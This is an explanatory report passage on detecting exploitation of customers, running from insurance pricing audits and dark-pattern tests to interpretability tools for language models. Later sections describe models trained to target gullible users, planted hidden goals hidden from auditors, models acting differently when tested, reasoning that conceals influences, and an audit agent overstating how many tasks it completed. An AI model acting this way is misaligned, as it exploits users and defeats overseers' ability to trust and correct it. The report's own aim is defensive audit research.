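Testing websites by hand is slow, because somebody has to click through every page and, in a paired test, do it twice. In *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026) studied whether an agent running on GPT-5 could do this work. Californian law gives people the right to see the data that companies hold about them. The agent visited the websites of 456 data brokers, looked for a way to request this data, and reported any of eight kinds of dark pattern it found. It never submitted a request, so the audit doesn't cover obstacles that appear afterwards.

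Human annotators had examined 100 of the sites. Where the agent completed the whole process, its best version agreed with their labels 86.7% of the time. It was right about 88% of the patterns it reported, but it found only 74.4% of those the annotators recorded. It had little trouble with patterns visible on a single page, such as unnecessary extra steps, but found just 40.5% of cases of hidden information, which often required opening collapsed sections or spotting disguised links.

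These figures leave out the sites where the agent got stuck. It completed the process on 87% of the 100 sites and 79% of the others, although it reported completing 95% and 89%. If the unfinished sites among the 100 had as many dark patterns per site as the completed ones, the agent found about 65% of the total. The true share may be lower, since confusing forms can cause an agent to get stuck. Browser and network faults caused 26.7% of the failures, and CAPTCHAs and other security barriers caused 25.8%. In another 24.4%, the agent reached a form but did not reveal all its fields.

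The accuracy figure may also be too high. The agent's instructions included examples, some of which came from the same 100 sites, and without examples it was right only 70.8% of the time. The human labels are uncertain too. Agreement between two annotators, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.52 on their first 20 sites and 0.74 on the next 20, after they had discussed their differences.

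Two such agents could run a paired cancellation test by following the same script from different accounts. People would still need to check the sites where either agent failed. *DECEPTICON* (2025) found that dark patterns can mislead such agents.

### Whether people notice

Customers don't reliably notice manipulation, which limits how far firms and regulators can rely on complaints. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies, one neutral and one containing a dark pattern, and asked whether either felt manipulative. When a chatbot recommended particular products unprompted, 91% noticed. Only 56% noticed padding, which drags out a conversation with needless detail and questions, and 50% noticed excessive flattery. One participant found it "heart-warming" that a chatbot praised a user for stopping their medication.

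People would probably notice less manipulation in ordinary use, where nobody asks them about it or shows them a neutral reply beside the manipulative one. All the participants were aged 18 to 29 and had recent experience with chatbots, so the study provides little evidence about older or less experienced users. It also reports conflicting overall recognition rates, 83% of all comparisons and an average of 7.5 patterns out of 11 (68%), so the rates for individual patterns are safer to use.

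People can follow bad advice and still be satisfied with the adviser. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which GPT-4o advisers had a hidden objective. Participants' odds of choosing the inferior option rose five- to eightfold. They still rated the advisers as helpful, so training on those ratings would have rewarded the manipulation.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, describes users who run informal tests by comparing answers from different chatbots and looking for inconsistencies. These tests can reveal flattery, but a user who sees only their own conversations can't tell whether the same chatbot gives better advice to a more confident person.

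### What paired tests can miss

Simulated customers can make a model look more manipulative than it is. When Akbulut and colleagues generated synthetic conversations, the model used manipulative tactics more often than it had with real people. They think this is because simulated participants interact differently.

The results of Eshuijs and colleagues suggest that simulated customers can also make an optimiser look better if the personas state their weakness outright, which few real customers do. A tester could use wording from real conversations instead, but it would then be harder to change only the sign of vulnerability.

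Labelling a simulated customer "anxious" or "lonely" also treats vulnerability as fixed. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) reports that people's susceptibility varied with how a model framed its message. Appeals to authority and emotion had the strongest effects, and some changes in behaviour were still present a week later. The same customer might ignore a discount but give in to a warning from an apparent expert, so each persona needs to be tested with several kinds of pressure.

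The test also has to use the version of the system that customers use. Sycophancy varies with how people access a model, according to *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*. Kran and colleagues could not systematically test the private instructions that companies add to their chatbots, and those instructions may contain the sales goal. A model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

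Even a realistic test can reveal only reactions to the signs that the tester thought to vary. Ten yes-or-no signs produce 1,024 combinations, and a system may react to only one of them, such as a recent bereavement combined with late-night use. Classifiers are similarly weaker on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training. When Jiang and colleagues trained theirs on three kinds of vulnerability and tested them on a fourth, they ranked an exploitative reply above an innocent one 73% of the time, compared with 84% after training on the same number of examples covering all four.

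## Tests on a firm's own outcome data

A firm can also look for exploitation before anyone complains, using its records of what real customers paid, what it expected them to cost and whether they stayed.

### Explaining what cost does not

*Residual analysis* subtracts expected cost from price and looks for patterns in what is left. An insurer needs the price of each policy, the expected claims and the cost of selling and running it. It works out the margin in pounds and fits an equation such as

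margin = a + b × years with the insurer + c × auto-renewal + d × predicted chance of staying + remainder,

where auto-renewal is 1 for customers who have it and 0 for the rest. If b is £6, each extra year adds £6 to the margin among customers who are alike on the other two signs. The signs overlap, so the insurer should also test each one alone. A surcharge on people who are likely to stay could appear entirely in d and leave b near zero, even though long-standing customers pay more.

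A customer's predicted chance of staying depends on the price. If the insurer uses the prediction at the price it quoted, a passive customer facing a steep increase may look like someone about to leave. The insurer should instead predict how likely each customer would be to stay if every customer faced the same increase, say 5%.

Chan and colleagues used a version of this method to measure price walking before and after the British ban, adjusting for the customer's year of birth and postcode area, the product and the year. The FCA's *ICOBS 6B.2 Setting renewal prices*, the part of its rulebook that contains the ban, includes a similar check. The FCA does not expect the difference between the price an insurer charges and its price for the risk to grow with the customer's tenure.

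Removing tenure from a pricing model may not remove the price gap between long-standing and new customers. Suppose a model with no tenure input charges customers with no email address on file £40 more, beyond the cost of postage. If 80% of long-standing customers and 20% of new ones have no email address, this adds an average of £32 to long-standing customers' prices and £8 to new customers' prices, leaving a gap of £24.

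To find such a proxy, the insurer can try to predict tenure from the model's remaining inputs. It can then recalculate all prices with the best predictors set to the same value for every customer, and see whether the gap closes.

An analyst can also hide the gap by accident. If she controls for whether the email address is missing, b falls to zero, because customers with the same email status pay the same margin whatever their tenure. The calculation has already subtracted expected cost, so further controls need a good reason. For example, Chan and colleagues adjusted for year of birth, which could conceal a surcharge on older people whom insurers expected to stay. Their estimate of the ban's effect on motor prices was similar when they left out the customer and product controls.

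### When the cost figures are wrong

An error in the cost model can create or hide a gap. In this invented example, the insurer charges new customers £260 and long-standing customers £280.

| Customers | True cost | Recorded cost | True margin | Measured margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | £220 | £220 | £40 | £40 |
| Long-standing, cost of phone calls left out | £240 | £220 | £40 | £60 |
| Long-standing, claims overestimated | £220 | £240 | £60 | £40 |

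Missing data alone makes the second row look like exploitation. In the third row, the insurer does charge long-standing customers £20 more, but the analysis does not detect it.

Phone calls can complicate these tests because, as Chan and colleagues point out, customers who phone instead of going online cost more to serve and overlap with groups, such as the elderly, whom price walking may have hit hardest. An insurer that blames a gap on service costs should therefore have to show what those customers' calls cost.

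To check whether it overestimates claims, the insurer can compare expected claims with the claims it later paid, separately for each length of tenure and over several years. Several firms told Chan and colleagues that they had changed how they estimated claims during the period studied. An insurer that has made such a change should apply one version of its cost model to every year before comparing margins.

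A rough check is sometimes enough to cast doubt on cost as the explanation for a price difference. Adams, Baker and colleagues (2015), in *Encouraging consumers to act at renewal*, found that at three home insurers, customers who had stayed for five years paid 70% more on average than new customers. At the one home insurer where they could check, expected claims did not rise with tenure.

Even a correctly measured gap may exist only because bargain hunters leave and customers on more expensive policies stay. The insurer can distinguish this from price walking by following the same customers from year to year and checking whether its margins on them rise.

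### A reminder as an experiment

Residual analysis shows which customers pay more than the cost of serving them explains, but a subscription service may charge everybody the same. Such a service can find out how much of its revenue depends on inertia by reminding a random group of customers that they are paying and telling them how to cancel. Card replacements provided a similar natural experiment, except that they also stopped the payment unless the customer acted, while a reminder lets it continue by default.

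Suppose a service charges two groups of 10,000 customers £10 a month and sends a reminder to only one group. A month later, 9,000 people in the group without a reminder are still paying, compared with 7,200 in the group that got one. Monthly revenue is £90,000 from the first group and £72,000 from the second. The £18,000 difference means that a fifth of the first group's revenue depended on customers not being prompted. With groups this large, the 95% margin of error on the 18-point difference in retention is about one point.

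Some people may cancel by mistake or in a hurry, so the service should also count those who come back. Suppose that after three months 400 people have rejoined in the reminded group and 40 in the other, and nobody else has left. The groups now have 7,600 and 9,040 paying customers, and the dependent share has fallen to 16%. Rejoining also takes effort, so some people who regret leaving may not do it. The service should therefore ask a random sample of leavers whether they would reverse their decision, and ask the same of people who stayed.

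The result applies only to the time of measurement, since some customers who weren't reminded will eventually leave anyway. It also doesn't show that the service treats passive customers worse than others. To find that out, the firm would need to check whether the service steers passive customers to more expensive plans or harder ways to cancel, or keeps choosing designs that raise the dependent share.

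A small effect is harder to interpret, because customers may be content or may not have read the message. In surveys of people who had renewed with two insurers, Adams and colleagues found that more than a quarter had not read their renewal notice or did not remember getting one. The firm should test several wordings and channels before it concludes that customers are staying by choice.

The test also produces a list of people who ignored a clear reminder. That list would help a pricing model predict which customers will accept an increase, so the firm needs to keep the individual results out of its pricing data.

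### Renewal notices in trials and in the market

Adams and colleagues ran trials of this kind for the FCA between July 2014 and February 2015, with about 300,000 customers of one home insurer and two motor insurers. The insurers assigned customers to groups by a character in their postcode or the last digit of their policy number. Some customers got the standard renewal notice, while others got a version showing last year's premium, a simpler letter, a leaflet on shopping around or a later reminder.

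Showing last year's premium was the only change that clearly increased switching or negotiating. Among customers with combined home insurance, it raised the share who did either by 3.2 percentage points. The insurer's base rate is confidential, but Adams and colleagues put the relative increase at 11% to 18%. The effect was larger for people with bigger percentage price rises.

| Price rise offered | Effect on combined home insurance | Effect on contents insurance |
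|---|---|---|
| Smallest quarter | +1.2 points | Not significant |
| Second quarter | +2.3 points | Not significant |
| Third quarter | +4.7 points | Not significant |
| Largest quarter | +4.7 points | +2.9 points |

Leaflets made no difference, and bullet points in the home insurer's letter slightly reduced switching and negotiating. A firm that tested only a leaflet might have concluded that its customers were happy to stay.

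None of the changes had a significant effect on switching or negotiating at the motor insurers. At one of them, average prices had not risen at renewal and 47% of customers already switched or negotiated. Survey answers there, from only 7.4% of the customers approached, suggest that showing last year's premium led another 7.3% of customers to shop around, and a reminder letter another 10.6%. Adams and colleagues think many of them decided that they already had a good deal, which is what one would hope to find at a firm that doesn't depend on inertia.

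From April 2017, rules required insurers to show last year's premium on every renewal notice and to encourage customers to shop around. The FCA estimated savings of £185 million a year, within a range of £39 million to £330 million, and the rules cost about £4 million a year. But customers' reactions were almost the reverse of those in the trials. Switching and negotiating rose in motor and pet insurance and fell in home insurance.

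Frontier Economics, a consultancy, called the findings "mixed and surprising". One reason for the difference is that insurers could respond to the rules. In the trials, Adams and colleagues measured how customers reacted to prices insurers had already set. Once every notice had to show the increase, home and motor insurers raised renewal prices by less than they otherwise would have, perhaps because they expected customers to spot the increase.

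The FCA also compared the average increase shown on a notice with the saving people said they would need to switch. In home insurance the increase was £16 and the required saving £29, so the notice may have reassured people that shopping around wasn't worth the trouble. In motor insurance the increase was £60 and the required saving £32. Last year's premium is a poor benchmark for someone who was already overpaying, because a small increase doesn't show that the price was already too high.

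Pet insurers raised renewal prices faster than they would have without the rules. The FCA could not establish why, but suggests that owners attached to their pets may be less sensitive to price, which would make increases profitable. A firm that makes a reminder permanent should therefore repeat the experiment after its pricing model has had time to adjust.

### Where each gain comes from

An optimiser can become exploitative gradually, through a series of updates that each look successful. *Drift monitoring* checks which customers produced the extra profit from each update. The firm gives the new version to a random group of customers and keeps the old version for the others. It then calculates the gain separately for inactive customers, those who rarely contact the firm and those who show signs of vulnerability.

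Here is an invented firm with 100,000 customers, 20,000 of them inactive. The table shows what three updates would earn across all its customers.

| Update | Total gain | Gain per inactive customer | Gain per other customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | £100,000 | £1.00 | £1.00 |
| Second | £100,000 | £2.50 | £0.63 |
| Third | £100,000 | £6.00 | −£0.25 |

Managers who see only the total profit will judge all three updates equally successful. But by the third update, all the profit comes from inactive customers, who are also paying for slightly better deals for everyone else.

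A rising share justifies investigation but doesn't prove exploitation. Previously inactive customers might bring in more money because the update led them to use the service again. The firm should check whether these customers received more for what they paid, and whether its margin on them rose or the cost of serving them fell.

The firm has to define the groups before the update, using behaviour that the new version could not have affected. Otherwise, an update that drives away active customers, as the invented insurer's £80 margin did, will change who is in each group as well as the profit. Customers who leave must stay in the comparison and be counted as bringing in nothing.

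Comparing each version only with the last one can also miss a slow change. Ten updates that each take another £1 from inactive customers add up to £10. Keeping a small random group on a version from a year or two earlier would reveal the total, but would delay improvements for that group. TikTok kept a control group that did not get certain safety changes, which shows that a platform can maintain such a comparison. It also shows that holding people back can expose them to harm, so the group should always get fixes for known dangers.

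Some insurers already compare outcomes between groups of customers. In 2024 the FCA reviewed papers that 20 larger insurance firms had given their boards and committees. Firms that compared customers by tenure, age or residency status found different outcomes and then investigated further or acted. But the FCA did not consistently see such comparisons, and reports on value for money often covered little more than how many reviews staff had completed and whether they were on time. The good practice the FCA describes does not include tracing the gain from a model update to the customers it came from.

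### Thresholds and repeated alarms

The firm should decide in advance how large a gap will trigger an investigation, because statistical significance is a poor guide on its own. With a million policies, a gap of 50p may be statistically significant but too small to matter. A gap of £50 among 20 people may be serious without reaching significance.

Suppose margins have a standard deviation of £80. When a group of 100 people is compared with a very large group, the 95% margin of error is about £16, so the firm can't reliably distinguish a £10 surcharge from none. With 1,000 people, it is about £5. If a small group's result has a wide margin of error, the firm should report it as unresolved and combine several months of data or similar products before declaring the group safe.

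Finer categories make the problem worse. Chan and colleagues divided home and motor insurance into about 15,000 groups of similar policies, and half of the groups contained six policies or fewer. With their most detailed set of controls, they could not estimate a tenure effect for 82% of the groups. Those groups held only about 1% of the policies, so leaving them out hardly affects an estimate for the whole market, but it would matter to customers in a small scheme, such as one for retired people.

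Monitoring also produces false alarms. A firm that checks ten groups every month runs 120 tests a year, and at the usual 5% threshold it can expect about six alarms even if nothing is wrong. It could set a much stricter threshold, but would then miss more real gaps. It could also repeat the test on fresh data after every alarm and act only if the second test raises an alarm too. The chance of two false alarms in a row is 1 in 400, so the firm would act on a false alarm about once every three years, though it would take a little longer to respond to a real problem.

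A fixed threshold can become a target. If the firm rejects any model with a tenure gap above £10 and keeps trying new versions, it may end up with one whose gap is £9.90. The firm should look at the gap's trend as well as whether it is below the threshold, and keep some tests out of the process that selects models.

Thresholds remain a weak point in practice. In July 2026 the FCA's *Outcomes monitoring* (2026) reported on how financial firms monitor what happens to their customers. Simmons & Simmons' *Consumer Duty* says the review covered 56 firms in a range of sectors. According to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA findings of consumer duty outcomes monitoring* (2026), some frameworks did not clearly define good and poor outcomes or explain the thresholds for judging them.

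### Recording vulnerability

The FCA expects firms to be able to show whether vulnerable customers get outcomes as good as other customers', but many firms do not know which of their customers are vulnerable. Age is easy to record but is a poor proxy for vulnerability. In the renewal trials, showing last year's premium had much the same effect on all age groups.

Firms often learn of illness, bereavement or money trouble only when a customer tells them, so their records miss the people who never get in touch. Suppose 300 of an insurer's 1,000 customers are vulnerable and the insurer overcharges each of them by £20. Seventy-five of them telephone, and staff record their vulnerability and remove the surcharge. The other 225 still overpay but are recorded as ordinary customers, which raises the average surcharge among the 925 customers not recorded as vulnerable to about £5. The insurer's figures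 will therefore show that it charges vulnerable customers about £5 less than everybody else.

The law also limits what firms can record. UK data protection law places health information in a special category, which a firm may use only if it meets an extra condition. One such condition is explicit consent, but many passive customers will never answer the request. Another, in the Data Protection Act 2018, covers checks on whether people in different states of health receive equal treatment. A firm cannot rely on that condition to make decisions about particular individuals. It could therefore use the data to find a gap in treatment, but would need another legal basis to use the same records to decide whom to refund.

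A firm could instead ask an outside researcher to survey a random sample of customers, match their answers to what they paid and return only averages for each group, so that the pricing team would not see individual customers' vulnerabilities. The FCA's market study matched survey answers to payments in a similar way. However, the customers who answer may not be typical. In the surveys by Adams and colleagues, 15.1% of the customers approached at one insurer and 7.4% at another took part, and their rates of cancelling and negotiating differed markedly from those of customers in the full trials.

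## Looking inside the model

Outcome data show how a system has treated people, but not which inputs led to that treatment. A firm that holds the model can rerun it with any input changed, without involving a customer.

### Pricing and ranking models

A *partial-dependence curve* shows how a model's average output changes with one input. Suppose a pricing model's inputs include a loyalty score, the predicted chance that a customer will renew. An analyst takes 10,000 policies due for renewal, sets every score to 50%, leaves the other inputs alone and averages the resulting prices. She then repeats this with other scores. For n customers, the curve at score s is

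average price(s) = (1/n) × Σ price(s, customer i's other inputs).

In this invented example, the average price is £240 when the predicted loyalty score is 50%, £250 at 70% and £285 at 90%. The homes are the same each time, so the £45 rise comes from how the model responds to predicted loyalty. Plotting the curve for the margin alone would show whether differences in expected claims explain the rise.

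An average can hide opposite effects. If a high score adds £60 for customers with no email address and takes £60 off for an equal number of others, the average curve is flat. Drawing a separate curve for each customer would show both effects.

*Feature attribution* explains a single price by dividing it among the inputs. One common method, which uses Shapley values, starts with a reference customer's inputs and switches them one at a time to those of the customer in question. It does this in every possible order and averages the change in price that each input causes.

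Both methods can give misleading results when inputs are correlated. Suppose the model adds £40 for anyone who is on auto-renewal or never logs in, and both are true of one customer. Whichever sign the method switches first accounts for the whole £40 and the other adds nothing, so each gets £20. With ten interchangeable signs, each gets £4, and a reviewer who ignores anything under £5 will miss the surcharge. Changing one sign alone would not reveal the surcharge either, as in a paired test, so the analyst should change them all together.

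Changing one correlated input can also create impossible customers, such as a 19-year-old driver who has held a policy for ten years. The training data contains no such customers, so the model's price for them means little, but it still enters the average. Restricting the curve to realistic combinations would avoid this but mix the effect of tenure with that of age, because customers who have stayed ten years are also older.

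The same methods work on a feed. An analyst can raise the number of late-night sessions in a user's record and see whether the ranking changes. But many recommenders describe each user with a long list of unlabelled, learned numbers. Attributing a recommendation to the 37th number doesn't explain it until someone works out what that number encodes. Language models pose the same problem on a much larger scale.

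### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers, called its *activations*. In the chatbot LLaMa2Chat-13B, each list has 5,120 numbers.

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on activations to read out what they encode. To build one for distress, a researcher collects conversations labelled distressed or calm, records the activations at the end of each, and fits a weight to every number. For a new conversation with activations h, the probe calculates

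probability of distress = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b)),

where w · h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results, and b is a constant. With just two activations, 2 and −1, weights of 1.5 and 0.5, and b = 0, the sum is 2.5 and the probability is 92%.

A probe's accuracy depends heavily on the test data. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026), in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, trained probes on four small models to recognise social media posts about self-harm. The best probe for each model ranked a self-harm post above an ordinary one 70% to 82% of the time on one dataset and 92% to 97% of the time on another. On the harder dataset, the probes missed figurative language and wrongly flagged mental health campaigns and posts about somebody else's crisis.

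A *sparse autoencoder* doesn't need labelled examples. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a large dictionary of patterns d, each with a strength f:

h ≈ f₁ × d₁ + f₂ × d₂ + …

Training penalises it for using many patterns at once, so most patterns have zero strength for any given text. A researcher then reads the texts in which a pattern is strongest and labels it. This could reveal a sign of susceptibility that nobody had thought to look for, although a label such as "lonely user" is only an interpretation of examples.

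*Steering* changes the activations while the model is running. One way to find a direction v is to subtract the average activations for calm users from those for distressed users. The researcher then adds some amount α of it:

h′ = h + α × v.

If a model is steered along a direction associated with user distress and its replies change as they would for a more distressed user, the direction influences the model's behaviour. Researchers have used steering to make Llama 2 chat models more or less sycophantic, according to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026).

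### A chatbot's estimate of its user

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) used probes to read LLaMa2Chat-13B's internal estimate of a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They trained the probes on conversations in which language models role-played users with assigned attributes, and the probes recovered those attributes with 94% to 98% accuracy.

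The researchers then altered the estimate. For each attribute, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style hair for a formal event, and steered the estimate in opposite directions. GPT-4 could match the answers to the settings for 93% to 100% of the questions. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's status to low, it said there were no direct flights.

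The probes that were most accurate at reading an attribute were not the best at changing the model's answers. For gender, steering with the most accurate probe succeeded on 80% of questions, compared with 93% for a slightly less accurate one. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) helps explain this. A probe uses whatever separates two groups, including differences that have little influence on behaviour. In the paper's tests, the probes' directions overlapped only partly with the difference between the groups' averages (0.25 to 0.46, where 1 means the same direction), and they steered weakly. A model may therefore use an attribute even if steering along a probe's direction has little effect.

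### Trust, distress and dependence

Later research has moved beyond demographics. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, warn that an assistant might infer that a user is paranoid and then reinforce unfounded fears. They trained one language model to answer questions about another's activations, and checked the answers against what the second model's replies implied about the user. On real conversations, the answers matched the user's actual gender 61% of the time and the gender implied by the replies 73% of the time. The implied trait matters more in a test for exploitation, because a model can mistreat someone it has wrongly classed as gullible.

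Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, read 13 user attributes from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The attributes include whether the user seems to trust AI, whether they want the truth or only confirmation, and whether they seem stressed or sad. These appear to be the closest that published research has come to reading a user's gullibility and dependence from a model.

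In the study, probes trained on users who stated their traits outright scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on similar conversations, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural ones. Probes trained and tested on natural conversations scored about 0.7. An auditor who trains a probe on personas that state their weakness may therefore get one that fails on real customers.

The models also barely distinguished a trusting user from a well-meaning one. The direction from sceptical to trusting was nearly parallel to the direction from malicious to benign intent. When the researchers pushed one model to see the user's intent as more benign, the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 98% to 62%. If a model gives worse advice after an auditor makes the user seem more trusting, it may simply have become less suspicious of the user.

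In *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation*, Star, Aquilina and Lin (2026) fed two models real Reddit posts a piece at a time and used probes to track each model's estimate of the writer's distress. Across more than 6,200 replies, both models offered fewer facts, skills and explanations as that estimate rose. This may be tact, or it may deprive people of guidance when they most need it. The researchers caution that an accurate probe doesn't prove that the model relies on the information the probe detects.

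In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) did test whether a model's responses rely on its internal representation of the user, though only for demographic cues and mainly for film recommendations. They compared conversations that hinted at a user's race, gender or age with matched neutral ones. In the conditions where recommendations changed most, the size of the change correlated with the size of the difference inside the model, at up to 0.87. Removing that internal difference could suppress the change, often more effectively than telling the model to ignore demographics. Whether they could remove one attribute's influence without disturbing another's depended on the model and the attribute.

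### From encoding to exploitation

An argument from a model's internals that reward training has taught it to exploit people would have three steps:

1. The model encodes how susceptible a user is.
2. The encoding becomes stronger during reward training.
3. Changing the encoding changes how the model treats the user.

Only changing the model's encoding of user vulnerability can show that the model uses it. Training an assistant to be more caring might well strengthen this encoding, because a caring assistant also has to recognise distress. Exploitation also doesn't require a stronger encoding, since a model that already recognises dependent users may only have to learn a new way of responding to them.

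A model can use its estimate of a user's vulnerability without exploiting the user. If a caring assistant suggests a helpline to distressed users, removing its estimate of distress will change its replies. The researcher therefore has to measure whether the estimate leads the model to treat users worse, and whether it did so before the reward training.

### An experiment nobody appears to have run

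The models that Williams and colleagues trained to win approval from simulated users would be good subjects. A researcher could compare the original model, a version trained with 2% gameable users, and a control version trained the same way on users who all reward good advice. She would save a copy of both trained versions after every training round.

She would then train a probe to tell gameable users from others. The users' writing style should be the only clue, as in two of the tasks used by Eshuijs and colleagues. If notes in the prompt described the users as gullible, the probe could probably identify them before training began, which would make it hard to see the encoding get stronger.

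Finally, she would steer each model on new conversations, using the difference between the two groups' average activations. *TrustMI* (2026), which studies whether assistants trust what users tell them, steers only on the user's message, before the model starts to reply. Doing the same here would change how the model represents the user without directly altering its writing. A judge who didn't know which replies came from steered models would then count the harmful ones. These invented results would be strong evidence of learned exploitation.

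| Harmful replies to | Original model | Control version | Version trained with gameable users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Ordinary users, susceptibility added | 2% | 1% | 55% |
| Gameable users | 2% | 1% | 80% |
| Gameable users, susceptibility removed | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| Gameable users, random direction removed | 2% | 1% | 79% |

Comparing the result with that of a random direction shows whether the effect comes from disturbing the model in general. If removing the model's representation of susceptibility had no effect, the model might still be using another encoding of it. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites a study that found more than 800 independent directions that each made a model write code.

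Nobody appears to have published this experiment. Williams and colleagues examined their models' replies, benchmark scores and written reasoning. Researchers studying user models have used ordinary models that weren't trained to target anyone. The experiment would take fairly little compute and effort, since Williams and colleagues' main model has only 8 billion parameters and their training code is public.

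This test would be harder to run on a commercial chatbot, because nobody has a list of its gameable users. The developer could start with people who gave a thumbs-up to advice that a judge considers harmful. But a working probe for susceptibility would also help a firm choose whom to exploit. Holmov and colleagues warn that their method could be misused to profile users.

### Blind audits of planted goals

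Researchers have tested auditing tools on models with other hidden goals. In an *auditing game*, one team plants a goal in a model and other teams try to discover it. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of four human teams found the goal. Those three teams could inspect the model's internals and its training data, while the fourth could only query the model.

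Human teams can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. The agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right, which is a generous standard.

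| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus the model's continuations of many raw texts | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus many user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus replies that the model had to begin with chosen words | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools need no access to activations. In each, a helper model writes a varied set of prompts and collects the results. Tools that used the model's internals helped somewhat with the easiest models, raising success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. These tools made the agent slightly worse on the models with the stronger training against confessing. Steering towards honesty made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort following these false leads.

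Agents also failed to use good evidence. In one case, a sparse autoencoder picked out patterns related to competitive programming, which pointed towards the model's habit of writing code that passes only the known tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. The results partly reflect the ability of the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might do better.

One of the planted behaviours closely resembles targeting. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through conversation, and none of the internal tools helped. But when the agent had the model write the user's side of conversations, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. Following this clue, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on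 another, which had learned only from the assistant's side of its example conversations. A developer could try the same method on a chatbot trained on user ratings to see whether it writes unusually dependent or gullible users.

These success rates may not carry over to behaviour a model learns from rewards. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour by training on example conversations or documents that described it. Such narrow training tends to leave small, readable traces, whereas behaviour learned from rewards may be more diffuse. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that the training method strongly affects how interpretable these models are, and that more realistic training often makes them harder to interpret. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also describes it as unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours help with natural ones. The models that learned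 to target gameable users would be a more realistic test, because nobody gave them examples of targeting to copy.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they reply, and a developer can read it. If a model writes that a user is gullible and will accept a worse deal, the developer has a strong reason to investigate. But the reasoning can leave out what influenced the reply. It can also make harmful behaviour that was rewarded in training sound kind, as it did in the models trained on gameable users.

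Models often seem not to mention what influenced them. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *user awareness in frontier models*, gave models the same tasks under different users' names. When the user was Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's stated confidence that it would do what it had just said it would do fell by 5 percentage points. Across the main experiments, a judge model found a mention of who the user was in only 118 of 14,066 trials. The researchers could see only summaries of Claude's reasoning, which may have left some mentions out.

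Of 24 models from six families, 22 reported lower confidence when the user was Askell than with ordinary users. The user's identity appeared in 64% of the older GLM-4.6's reasoning, but in less than 3% for the latest GPT and Claude models. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, also recent, the figure was 63%. The changes in behaviour were small and not obviously harmful, and they concerned well-known people rather than vulnerable ones. But they show that a model can treat people differently without writing down why.

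When the researchers told Claude outright that the user worked in AI alignment, its reasoning mentioned the user far more often than when it recognised a name, and turning reasoning off shrank the effect much more. Written reasoning may therefore be a better guide when the model has to work something out than when it reacts to a familiar cue. That would make it a poor way to detect learned targeting, which may need no deliberation.

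Auditors may depend more than they realise on models disclosing their biases in their reasoning. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models and measured how often the models' reasoning openly used a bias when that bias had affected the answer. The more often this happened, the more often an auditing agent without tools for looking inside the model found the bias (correlation 0.79).

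A developer can use the same measure to judge how strongly a lack of such mentions suggests that the model isn't exploiting users. Suppose a model mentions a user's susceptibility in 2% of the conversations in which it exploits them. Reading the reasoning from 50 such conversations gives a 64% chance of finding at least one mention, and reading 149 gives a 95% chance. If the model exploits only one user in 50, a random sample would need about 7,450 conversations to include 149 with exploitation.

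Penalising a model for stating its judgement of a user could make matters worse. Holmov and colleagues point out that the model may stop stating the judgement but still act on it, which would leave the developer with less to inspect.

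## Who can run these tests, and who is obliged to

Usually only a model's developer has the access needed to read its activations. Regulators, outside researchers and a customer's own AI agent have less access, which limits the tests they can run.

| Tester | What it can see | Tests it can run |
|---|---|---|
| The firm | Rewards, model weights, prices, costs and each customer's outcome | All of them |
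| A regulator | Data and documents it has the power to demand | Residual analysis and paired tests; model inspection if it has the access and the staff |
| Outside researchers | Public behaviour, open models, and data that firms share | Paired tests, accounts with a history, inspection of open models |
| A customer's AI agent | Its owner's quotes, bills and screens | Comparing its owner's price with other quotes |

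The invented insurer that charges £40 extra to customers with no email address on file can find the surcharge by residual analysis. The FCA could do the same with the insurer's cost estimates, though some firms in its market study had not kept theirs. Researchers could find it with paired quotes if they thought to vary the email address. A customer's agent would see only a renewal price of £300, and could not tell a £40 surcharge from £40 charged for extra risk.

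The agent can run one useful test by asking the same insurer for a quote as a new customer and comparing the two prices. One pair of prices is weak evidence, but a company that runs agents for thousands of customers could pool their results, with consent, and do much of what researchers do.

### The UK duty to monitor outcomes

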